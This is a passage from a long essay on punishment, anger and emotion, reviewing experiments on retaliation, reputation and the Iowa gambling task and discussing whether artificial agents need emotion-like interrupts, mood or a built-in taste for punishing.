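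Second players who felt angry but not guilty always retaliated, while those who felt both angry and guilty never did. This difference was statistically significant, but there were only about 20 opportunities to retaliate, so the true pattern is surely less tidy. Those who felt guilty after being punished also returned 50 points more on average in the next game, whereas those who didn't feel guilty returned 9 points fewer, though that difference might be due to chance.

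The punishment didn't seem to produce the guilt. Among second players who had returned too little, those whom the first player punished felt no guiltier than those whom he let off, but punishment made them angry. This is discouraging for a victim who hopes that hurting the thief will make him see that he wronged her. If the thief doesn't retaliate, it may be because he already knew he had wronged her.

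Retaliation makes punishing more expensive. The first players' losses from retaliation raised their cost of taking away a point from 0.25 points to about 0.40. Retaliation could matter more in the repeated theft game. Suppose a punished thief has a 40 per cent chance of retaliating by paying 1 unit to cost the victim 6. Punishing him then costs her 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 units on average. If punishment still protects 4 units in every later round, she punishes when her discount factor is at least 0.46, compared with 0.2 when he never retaliates. A reputation for temper can therefore protect a thief from punishment, in the same way that a victim's anger protects her from theft.

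### Whether punishing pays

The option to punish more than doubled what the second players returned in Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment, but it didn't make the players richer overall, because punishment and retaliation destroyed much of the extra wealth that cooperation created. Players earned an average of 189 points with punishment and 231 without it in the first game, and 187 with it and 183 without it in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

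*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar result. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could also pay to reduce the other player's earnings. Adding this option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned the most tended not to use it. Luck may explain some of that correlation, because a player whose partners keep defecting earns less and has more reason to punish, even if punishing itself does not lower his earnings.

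*When Punishment Pays* criticises the design. Players who punished could not cooperate in the same move, whereas most experiments put punishment in a separate stage. Players also met in pairs, where tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation. In a larger group, someone who stops cooperating hurts the other cooperators as well as the free rider, so being able to punish only the free rider is more valuable. That is a good reason not to apply the result to groups, but the paper's conclusion that the issue of punishment doesn't arise in pairs goes too far, since the victim in the repeated theft game has no cooperation to withdraw.

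In practice, though, punishing a partner often doesn't help. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had strong and weak players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a punishment option. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well had no further benefit. Punishment sometimes made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

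Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly benefited groups in the longer games. The four-player game described earlier shows why. A player who withholds his 10 units costs the group a net 10 units a round, because the experimenter would have doubled them. Suppose another player pays 2 units to make him lose 12, and has to do this in five rounds before he starts contributing. The punishments destroy 70 units in total. In a 10-round game, his contributions in the remaining five rounds add only 50, so the group ends up 20 units worse off. In a 50-round game they add 450, and the group gains 380. Once everyone believes the threat of punishment, the group also stops losing units to it, since nobody has to carry it out.

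But more time doesn't help if people punish those who cooperate. Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In every group, some people punished those who had contributed generously, which is called antisocial punishment. In some groups, participants punished high contributors as much as low contributors, and this could cancel the effect of punishment on cooperation. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

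Researchers don't know exactly why people do this. Hopfensitz and Reuben suggest that free riders may expect generous players to punish them and retaliate in advance. Others may want to end up better off than their target, since punishing usually takes more from the target than from the punisher. In Claessens and colleagues' study, however, people punished non-thieves no less in game D, where both lose the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. Crockett and colleagues saw a few cases of people punishing trustees who had returned half, and the punishers spent as much on it in secret as in the open. That looks more like spite than an attempt to change anyone's behaviour.

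### What punishing tells an audience

Punishing can also benefit the punisher by changing what other people think of her. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, describe an onlooker who weighs what punishing would do for herself, for society and for the wrongdoer, and who also considers what an audience would conclude about her. For each action a, her utility is

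U(a) = α₁·self(a) + α₂·society(a) + α₃·target(a) + α₄·P(good impression | a),

where each α is the weight she puts on that consequence. The audience can't see these weights. It knows roughly how people with different weights behave, so it uses Bayes' rule to infer hers from what she does. She anticipates this inference and takes it into account when she decides.

A reputation for unselfishness can make costly punishment worthwhile. Suppose half of all onlookers are selfish and half are not, and that punishing costs 1 unit. Unselfish people punish 60 per cent of the time and selfish people 20 per cent. If an onlooker punishes, an observer should put the chance that she is unselfish at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If she doesn't, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33 per cent. Punishing therefore raises her chance of being thought unselfish by about 42 percentage points. If being thought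 unselfish is worth more than 2.4 units to her, she gains by punishing even if she doesn't care about the wrong.

Suppose punishers instead receive 1 unit, so that selfish people punish 80 per cent of the time while unselfish people behave as before. Someone who punishes now has only a 43 per cent chance of being unselfish, compared with 67 per cent for someone who refuses. If a good reputation is worth more than about 4.2 units, she should turn down the money and let the wrongdoer go.

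Radkani and colleagues point to experiments that fit both predictions. In one by Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), onlookers could spend up to 45 cents to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. They punished more often and more harshly when the punishment was visible to someone who would later decide whether to trust them with money. Jordan and Rand (2020) also found more punishment in front of such an observer, but less if the onlooker could first help someone, which is another way to look unselfish. Rai found that people were less willing to punish when offered a small payment than when offered nothing, but a very large payment made them willing again.

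Radkani and colleagues chose the model's parameters to reproduce these patterns, so the match shows only that the explanation could work. They also found no experiment that changed only the cost of punishing, which would test the model more directly. The presence of an audience can't easily explain punishment in anonymous games, unless people keep habits formed in public when they are in private, much as Krasnow and colleagues suggest they do with anger.

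The benefit to a punisher also depends on what the audience already believes. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 358 people stories about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punishes him harshly, mildly or not at all. If people believed the authority cared about justice, they took punishment as a sign that daxing was wrong, and harsh punishment as a sign that it was worse. If they thought the authority didn't particularly care about justice, punishment changed their view of daxing about half as much.

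When the story had already said that the act was wrong, people thought an authority who punished it cared more about justice than one who did nothing. When it had said that the act was harmless, they thought the punisher cared less about justice and was biased against the target. Two people who reason in the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a punisher if they start with different beliefs about the act. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* applies this to authorities with polarised audiences. A punishment meant to establish a norm among some people may make the authority look illegitimate to others.

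Claessens and colleagues suggest that people avoid punishing because it can make them look harmful or provoke retaliation, and that this caution persists in anonymous games where neither can happen. This may help explain why so many of their participants never punished.

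## What emotion does for human decisions

Anger moves people to punish, but it may affect how well they judge whether punishing is worthwhile. One old view is that emotion disturbs reasoning. In lecture slides published by the Collège de France, Elster quotes Seneca's remark that reason gives each side time and then takes more time to find the truth, while anger hurries. Seneca's example is the general Fabius, who rescued Rome by delaying, something angry people don't know how to do.

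The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that without emotion, people often reason badly about what to do. He had studied patients with damage to the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions in their own lives.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, named after the Greek word for body. It involves five steps:

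1. A choice turns out well or badly, and the person reacts emotionally, which includes bodily changes such as sweating or a faster heartbeat.
2. She learns to associate this bodily state with the kind of choice that led to it.
3. When she later considers a similar option, thinking about it brings the state back.
4. The state marks the option as good or bad. In Damasio's words, a negative marker is an "alarm bell" and a positive one a "beacon of incentive".
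5. She drops the options marked as bad and reasons about the rest.

She may not notice any of this, and her body may not change, because the brain can sometimes represent the bodily state without producing it. The markers help reasoning by reducing the number of options to compare. Suppose a victim once punished a thief who then beat her. The thought of punishing another thief may make her feel sick, so she rejects the idea before working out what she would gain. This saves time, but it is a mistake if the new thief is too weak to hit back.

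### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game to measure the patients' difficulties. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. She doesn't know how long the game will last or what the decks contain. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) gives the usual payoffs:

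| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the whole game, and someone who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) measured players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, focusing on the five seconds before each choice. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10 more, to ask players what they knew about it.

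Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks and to prefer the good ones, apparently before they could say which were which. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and clearly understood the decks by about the 80th. The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the bottom of the frontal lobes. They reacted to wins and losses after drawing a card, but they didn't sweat more beforehand, and they kept choosing the bad decks. Several did so even after working out which decks were bad. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that knowledge may not be enough for good decisions without unconscious biases.

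### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had told the experimenters, because the 1997 questions were open-ended and people often leave out things they are unsure of. They asked one group of 20 students the original questions and a second group of 20 students more specific ones. The second group rated each deck and said which they would choose if they had to stick to one. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how often it produced a loss and how large the losses were.

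The researchers began questioning the second group after 20 cards. Each time they asked, most participants could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far, and they did this more reliably than they chose those decks. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the two clear exceptions, one seemed to be playing at random, and the other gave the wrong figures but described the decks well enough in words.

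Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice. The 1997 analysis treated C and D as the right decks from the start, although A and B do better early in the game. Maia and McClelland judged each choice by what that player had seen so far, which is also how one should judge a rational agent. They claim only that the choices can be explained without unconscious markers, not that they have proved conscious knowledge guided them. They add that in the 1997 data, the preference for good decks before players had any hunch wasn't statistically significant.

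The sweating could also be a response to how much the payoffs vary, because they vary more in the bad decks. When Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Damasio's group replied that the response might now reflect a positive marker. That is possible, but then a player couldn't know from sweating alone whether to take a card or avoid it.

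Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answered that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not whether players know the facts. A person may know which deck is better and still need the signal to act on that knowledge. This is a fair defence, but it makes the case for the hypothesis depend mainly on the patients, who lost even though they knew which deck was better.

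### Why the patients kept losing

According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (2025), Bechara's group first considered that the patients might be too attracted by gains, too little affected by losses, or indifferent to the future. To distinguish between these explanations, the group reversed the game so that the losses came first and the gains later. Healthy players still learned to prefer the good decks and patients still didn't, so the group favoured indifference to the future as the explanation.

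Maia and McClelland object that nobody has to look ahead to do well in the original game, because players take any loss as soon as they draw the card. A player who cared only about the next card would do better with C or D, which gain an average of $25 a card, than with A or B, which lose an average of $25.

They suggest that the patients instead have trouble giving up a choice that used to work. Deck B pays $100 nine times before its first loss, so a player who keeps drawing from it is $900 ahead after nine cards and $250 behind after ten. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. In a simpler task, such patients learned normally which choice paid, but had trouble switching when the experimenters reversed the payoffs.

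If the patients couldn't mark options as good or bad, they should have failed the rearranged game too. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that switching requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. Many patients also do very well at a standard card-sorting test that requires noticing a rule change. These are real difficulties for Maia and McClelland's explanation. But if patients lack only the signal to stop, the hypothesis becomes much narrower. Emotion would help people abandon a choice that used to work, but they could find a good one in the first place without it.

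Later research has given the original hypothesis only modest support. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of 1,364 healthy people. In the 15 that allowed the comparison, people who sweated more before choosing tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in their results. In eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, at 0.10. Simonovic and colleagues think that journals probably published positive results more readily, and that inconsistent methods cast further doubt on both figures. Even a reliable correlation would also fit Maia and McClelland's suggestion that people sweat because they know a deck is risky.

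*The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 meta-analysis of people with brain injuries, notes that the early Iowa studies used small samples that sometimes overlapped. Two later studies of prefrontal damage found that patients did worse than healthy people wherever the damage was. Bechara and colleagues accept that damage outside the ventromedial region can lower scores, for example by impairing working memory. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that an emotional signal is missing.

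### Better gamblers and worse bargainers

In another game, damage to emotional circuits was an advantage. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), by Baba Shiv and colleagues including Bechara and Damasio, describes a game in which players started with $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or stake it on a coin toss. They lost the dollar if they lost the toss and received $2.50 if they won. A staked dollar returns $1.25 on average, so someone who stakes one every round can expect to finish with $25 and has only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing below $20. Patients with damage to circuits involved in emotion staked more often than healthy players and earned more. Healthy players became more cautious after losing, although the odds had not changed.

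Although this seems to contradict the Iowa results, patients may have behaved in much the same way in both games: they kept taking a risk that healthy players learned to avoid. This disposition lost them money in the Iowa game, where the risk was bad, and made them money in the coin game, where it was good. A rational agent would have told the two risks apart. In 2005, Bechara and colleagues acknowledged that emotion can lead to bad decisions, and left open when it helps and when it harms.

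*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, a 2021 study of a single patient with damage on both sides of the brain, found that the patient had an advantage in a betting task. Betting more didn't fully explain the advantage, and the researchers suggest that the patient was also less prone to certain biases. The study also found larger differences in surprise between winning and losing, which may fit earlier reports that such damage strengthens emotional reactions to chance outcomes. It therefore doesn't suggest that the damage removes emotion.

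In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2007), Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel tested patients with this damage as responders in the ultimatum game. The patients rejected more of the unfair offers than other people did. If damage to an emotional region turned people into cool maximisers of their own money, they should have accepted almost any offer. Koenigs and Tranel suggested that the region normally helps people regulate their emotions. On this account, the patients were at least as angry at an unfair offer as anyone else, but less able to restrain their anger.

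But rejecting an unfair offer can be rational. A responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 to make the proposer lose 8, which serves her goals if she values each unit the proposer loses at more than a quarter of one of her own. So we can't tell from the rejections alone whether the patients cared more about punishing the proposer, cared less about the money, or rejected offers they would have preferred to accept.

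A more direct test of rationality is whether preferences are consistent. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had patients choose repeatedly between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. Earlier studies had suggested that such patients have circular preferences, the kind a trader can exploit. Yu and colleagues found that the patients' choices varied more than other people's, but the variation was consistent with an underlying order of preference.

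### Where emotion enters a decision

Elster's account of rational choice shows how emotion could help one part of a decision while harming another. It has four parts: the action, the desires and beliefs behind it, and the information behind the beliefs. The beliefs must fit the information, and the agent must have gathered a sensible amount of it. Castellani (2009) explains in *Review of Reason and Rationality* that emotion can affect all four parts.

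An angry victim of theft can want the thief to suffer and still be rational. But she is being irrational if she believes a suspect is guilty because she wants someone to blame, stops looking for evidence too soon, or acts against her own judgement of what would be best.

Elster distinguishes two reasons why an emotional person might choose too quickly. The first is impatience, a desire for an early reward, which might lead her to take 3 units soon instead of 5 later. The second is urgency, a desire to act early. She might act now to get 3 units, even though she could act later and get 4 on the day the 3 would have arrived. Impatience can be an ordinary preference about time, which a discount factor expresses. Urgency is harder to justify, because in this example she loses a unit without getting the reward any sooner. But delay can be dangerous, and someone who meets a bear shouldn't spend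 long gathering information.

Some emotions enter a decision as part of its expected results. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) describes an investor who imagines how disappointed she would be if she bought a stock and its price fell. She is predicting disappointment rather than feeling it, and a rational agent who cares how she will feel can count the predicted feeling like any other result when she calculates expected value. The paper calls these expected emotions and distinguishes them from immediate emotions, which a person feels while choosing.

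People may punish because of an emotion they expect to feel. Elster discusses a brain-scanning experiment by de Quervain and colleagues (2004), in which players could punish someone who had treated them ungenerously. Eleven players imposed the maximum punishment when it cost them nothing. Among them, those with the most activity in reward-related brain circuits punished more severely when they had to pay. This suggests that they were paying for the satisfaction they expected, much as the angry victim accepts the loss of 1 unit for satisfaction worth 1.2. The result is tentative because it comes from only 11 people.

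### Anger, risk and blame

Immediate emotions are a greater threat to rationality because they can change what people believe. In a 2007 review of research from several disciplines, Pham found that emotional states distort people's beliefs and that people often attribute a feeling to the wrong cause. Someone who is upset about one thing may judge an unrelated thing more harshly. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (2024) reports that disgust unrelated to the decks interfered with players' choices in the Iowa game.

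In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people were pessimistic about risks while angry people were optimistic, though both emotions are unpleasant. Such optimism could lead a victim into a fight she should avoid. In the repeated theft game, if the thief retaliates 40 per cent of the time, she loses an average of 3.4 units by punishing him. If anger makes her put that chance at 10 per cent, she expects to lose only 1.6. She will then punish whenever her discount factor is above about 0.29, although punishing is worthwhile only above 0.46.

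Anger also affects blame. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock (1998) made some participants angry with a film clip, then asked them to judge unrelated cases of negligence. The angry participants were more punitive, but less so if they expected to justify their judgements to someone else. Institutions such as courts can therefore reduce the effect of anger on blame by requiring reasons.

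A mistake about blame can make someone act against her own retributive goals. The victim who valued punishing a guilty thief at 1.2 units, and counted punishing an innocent person as a loss of 10, needed to be more than 98 per cent sure of his guilt. Suppose the evidence supports only 90 per cent, but anger makes her 99 per cent sure, so she punishes him. Given the evidence and her own values, her expected gain from punishing him is 1.2 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.92 units. Anger has made her belief about this suspect less rational, but not her desire to see the guilty suffer.

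Wrongdoers also misjudge punishment. Elster notes that free riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiment expected others to be angrier with them than those others actually were. In another of Fehr's experiments, people who received an ungenerous share overestimated how often an onlooker would punish the person who had divided the money. Elster conjectures that guilt and fear mislead wrongdoers, while anger misleads victims. Either mistake could have useful effects. If a thief faces a 60 per cent chance of punishment, he expects to gain 0.4 by stealing. If guilt or fear makes him estimate the chance at 70 per cent, he expects to lose 0.2 and leaves the victim alone. An angry victim's optimism about retaliation can make her threats more believable, even though it also leads her to punish when she shouldn't.

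### Whether every rational agent needs emotion

The patient studies give some reason to think that people rely on emotion to act on what they know, though researchers still disagree about how. They don't show that an agent with a different design would need emotion, because it might do the same job another way. A brain region that contributes to emotion may also contribute to learning and self-control, so studying damage to it may not isolate the role of emotion.

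The Iowa game is easy to solve without any bodily signal. An agent could draw ten cards from each deck and record the results. It would lose $500 in total on A and B and gain $500 in total on C and D, so it would break even on the first 40 cards. If it drew the remaining 60 from C and D, which have the better averages, it would gain $1,500.

Damasio's idea is more plausible for decisions with many options and no clear figures, such as whether to trust a new business partner. A person can't work out every consequence, and a feeling based on experience may direct her to the few options worth thinking about. Pham found that people often judge an option's value by their emotional response to it. This shortcut is efficient and fairly consistent, but it is short-sighted and takes little account of quantity. An agent with limited time needs some shortcut, but the evidence doesn't show that it has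 to be emotional.

A defender of emotion could argue instead that without it, an agent would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A rational agent does need goals, and human goals are closely tied to feelings. But evidence from these patients can't settle whether goals require feelings, because the patients still had some feelings and still wanted things. Yu's patients, for example, still preferred some paintings and chocolate bars to others.

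## Whether an artificial agent needs emotions to pursue goals

Another argument that agents need emotion is based on how they have to be designed. Any real agent has several goals and limited time and computing power, so it has to decide what to attend to, when to stop searching and when to drop one task for another. Several theorists have argued that doing this well either requires emotion or produces it.

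### Simon's interrupts

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected to claims that machines would think as people do. He pointed out that human thinking begins in close association with feelings and serves many motives at once, while the programs of the time had no emotions and usually a single goal. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, set out to show in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) how a processor that does one thing at a time could have emotions and serve many motives. He was explaining people, but his explanation applies to any such processor, including a machine.

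Simon's processor runs a hierarchy of programs. To walk to a distant block, it alternates between a program for walking one block and a program for crossing a street, and each of those breaks down into steps. A search ends when it reaches its goal, finds something good enough, uses up its time or runs out of methods to try. The processor can queue several goals or treat them as joint conditions on a single choice, as when a hungry gentleman will eat only roast beef that he obtained legally, and only in his dinner jacket. Simon thought a processor could do all this without emotion, although he named two of the stopping rules "impatience" and "discouragement".

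The queue fails when a new goal can't wait. If a robot has 20 minutes of errands left when a car swerves towards it, it can't put "get out of the way" at the end of the list. Simon therefore added a process that checks for urgent conditions more or less continuously and can interrupt whatever program is running. In people, sudden noises, hunger and frightening memories can trigger it. The interruption replaces the person's current goals and often arouses the body, which produces the feeling. Simon identified emotion with this interruption mechanism.

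His theory explains why emotion fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist has one program for both talking and balancing and seldom needs the interruption. The theory also explains why dealing with other people is so emotional, since they are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. And it allows for harmful emotion, because an alarm that keeps going off also interrupts the response to it, and the person never manages to act.

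### Emotion as a by-product

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, began with how an agent's motives interact. An event that fulfils or violates one motive, or triggers a new one, can disturb processes that other motives have started. They therefore thought that understanding emotions required studying the architecture of a whole mind. Sloman later restated the main idea, that an intelligent agent with limited resources and changing motives in a complex, unpredictable world needs mechanisms that are "incidentally" capable of generating emotional states. To feel those emotions, the agent would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself.

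On Sloman's view, an agent needs mechanisms for handling urgent motives. These mechanisms can produce emotional states, but the agent doesn't need the emotional states themselves. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group his theory with Simon's as "conflict" theories, in which emotions are disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes between goals. But for Simon the interruption itself is useful, whereas a designer who accepted Sloman's theory might reasonably try to keep the mechanisms and reduce the disturbance.

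### Deciding what is relevant

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions limit what an agent thinks about by making some things stand out and pushing others into the background. An agent can use logic to work out what follows from a fact, but not to choose which of countless facts to think about. Checking each one for relevance would take too long, so something other than reasoning has to narrow the choice.

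A 1984 story by Daniel Dennett illustrates the problem. A robot must rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is also on the wagon and explodes. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can recognise irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it sits outside the room, working through thousands of them in order to ignore them.

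A frightened person would think only about the bomb. De Sousa is right that no agent can begin by reasoning about everything, and Damasio's markers would be one way to avoid doing so. But the argument shows only that something must select what to consider. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Few people would say that it needed emotions to do this.

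### The case for a scheduler

In *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a chapter of his book on suffering and artificial intelligence, Aapo Hyvärinen suggests that an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power might not need emotions, because its planning would always find the best course of action. The agent may not even need complete knowledge, since unlimited computing power would let it decide in advance what to do after every observation it might make. If a car swerved unexpectedly, the agent would already have planned its response.

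Real agents can't do that, but they can use a scheduler, as ordinary computers do. When someone presses a key, the processor suspends the program it is running, saves its place, handles the key press and then resumes. The rule for interrupting can be a simple calculation. If a robot loses 2 units by stopping and would lose 1,000 in a collision, it should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 0.2 per cent. The robot can store that threshold and compare its sensor readings with it, without working out anything else until it has stopped.

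In his paper, Simon describes EPAM, a program that simulated people learning lists of syllables, which a rotating drum displayed one at a time. When the drum turned, EPAM stopped what it was doing and attended to the new syllable. It therefore had a simple interrupt system, but it would be odd to say that the turning drum gave it an emotion.

### How much depends on the word

Much of the disagreement over whether artificial agents need emotions disappears once each side defines "emotion". Almost every useful robot needs emotions, and most computers already have them, if the word covers any mechanism that can interrupt a plan for something urgent. But the argument from limited computation doesn't show that any machine needs a felt state with a racing heart.

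The interrupt definition also fits ordinary usage rather badly. Hyvärinen points out that physical pain is the most basic interrupt, though people don't usually call it an emotion. A sudden craving for chocolate also interrupts people, so he concludes that acute desire counts as an emotion under the theory. The definition may also be too narrow. Simon admitted that his theory probably doesn't cover what someone feels while listening to beautiful music, and quiet sadness may not interrupt anything either.

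Under the broader notion of a functional emotion, an interrupt counts if it does enough of what emotions do. Fear narrows attention, changes goals, prepares a standard response such as freezing or fleeing, and is hard to argue away. A scheduler could have only some of these features, so there may be no exact point at which it counts as fear. The same difficulty applies to the emotion representations researchers have found in language models.

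A remaining question is whether the agent should be able to overrule its own alarms. Hyvärinen thinks interrupts have to be largely outside conscious control, since their purpose is often to stop conscious thought. If a busy planner can dismiss an alarm, the alarm may fail when it is needed. But an agent that can't dismiss its alarms has to obey even the badly tuned ones. People, for example, fear snakes and spiders more than cars, which are far more dangerous in a modern city. A robot's designer can at least retune the alarms. She could also let the planner cancel an alarm only after the robot has stopped, when it is safe to think.

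### Prediction errors and mood

Some theories describe emotions as quantities that an agent uses in learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which situations and actions are valuable. It keeps an estimate v of the reward to expect in each situation, and after receiving a reward r it revises the estimate:

δ = r − v

v becomes v + ηδ

Here δ is the reward prediction error, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A positive error could plausibly correspond to joy, and a negative one to disappointment.

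Some evidence suggests that human happiness works like this. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people chose between guaranteed sums and gambles, and reported how happy they were every two or three rounds. Their happiness depended less on their total winnings than on whether they were doing better than expected. It fitted a weighted sum of recent guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors, with older rounds counting for less. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played on their phones.

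Eldar and colleagues propose that mood is a running average of recent prediction errors. Their formula for the mood m is

m becomes m + η(δ − m),

and mood in turn changes how good the next reward seems:

v becomes v + η(δ + f·m),

where f sets the strength of the effect and m is the mood before the reward arrived. They offer this as a theory of people, but the formulas can run in any learning agent.

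Imagine a fruit-picking robot that expects 10 units from each of five trees. After good weather, every tree yields 20. With η at 0.5, f at 1 and a neutral mood to begin with, its estimates change like this as it visits the trees in turn:

| Tree | After one visit, no mood term | After one visit, with mood | After two visits, no mood term | After two visits, with mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 22.3 |
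| 2 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 20.8 |

Each pleasant surprise raises the robot's mood, so it learns faster from the next tree. By the fifth tree its estimate is almost right, while a robot without the mood term is still 5 units short. On the second round the good mood lasts too long and the robot's estimates are too high, though they are still slightly more accurate than the other robot's on every tree.

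A robot that knew all the trees depended on the same weather would do better still, because it could keep one estimate for the whole orchard and revise it at each tree. Its estimate would reach 19.7 for all five trees after one round and wouldn't overshoot later. Mood substitutes for that knowledge and takes little computation. Eldar and colleagues argue more generally that mood helps an agent that can't easily work out the causes of its rewards, provided that those rewards rise and fall together or a rise now predicts another soon.

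Mood misleads an agent when the rewards it receives are unrelated to each other. Suppose a trading agent in a neutral mood unexpectedly loses 4 units to a thief, which lowers its mood to −2. It next trades with an honest partner, who brings it 3 units as usual. There is no prediction error, but the agent's bad mood lowers its estimate of the partner from 3 to 3 + 0.5 × (0 − 2) = 2. If it knows that it can make 2.5 units by working alone, it stops trading with her. It then never learns that trading with her would still bring it 3 units, so it earns half a unit less in every later round because of an unrelated theft.

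People make similar mistakes. In another experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, participants played a set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among those who had reported being emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the second set and losers preferred the first.

Mood can also reinforce itself if the agent measures its surprises by how good the rewards seem rather than how good they are. Raising f to 1.5 would then make the robot's estimate of a single tree's yield swing above and below the true value forever, even if the yield never changed. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such a cycle may contribute to bipolar disorder.

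Later work has connected mood to momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks that carries over part of each earlier adjustment to the next. In *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (2022), Bennett, Davidson and Niv define mood as a running total of how much better the agent's actions were than what it would usually do, with older actions counting for less. They argue that an agent could use this total to approximate momentum. Momentum often speeds up training, and most engineers who build neural networks use some form of it. That is good evidence that a term like this can improve performance, but engineers used momentum for decades without thinking of it as a mood.

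### Frustration and anger

A negative prediction error is a simple measure of frustration, which Hyvärinen regards as the basis of suffering. He treats anger as a form of frustration whose standard response is retaliation. He thinks real anger is usually about other people, and that what people call anger about bad weather is little more than ordinary frustration. Retaliation protects the agent if others know that an attack will inevitably trigger it.

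However, an agent whose anger depends on prediction errors may stop punishing theft once it learns to expect it. Suppose the victim in the theft game is an artificial agent that must give up 1 unit to punish, and that gets satisfaction worth 0.3 units for each unit of frustration when it does. At first it expects to lose nothing, so a theft of 4 frustrates it by 4. Punishing is then worth 1.2, so it punishes. But with a learning rate of 0.5, it now expects to lose 2 at the next meeting. A second theft of 4 frustrates it by only 2, so punishing is worth 0.6 and it doesn't punish. A thief who understood this would accept one punishment and then keep stealing from the agent without being punished again.

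The agent has the same problem as the flexible victims that Morris and colleagues studied, who could unlearn the habit of punishing through experience. To keep deterring thieves, the agent would have to get angry about losses measured against a fixed standard, such as what it owned before the theft. Otherwise, it could come to accept robbery after being robbed often. Its designer would then have to decide what counts as its property.

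### Whether to build in a taste for punishing

Unlimited computing power would remove an agent's need for shortcuts, but it wouldn't make its threats credible. A designer could make them credible by giving the agent a preference for punishing, like the one MacIntosh's victim gives herself.

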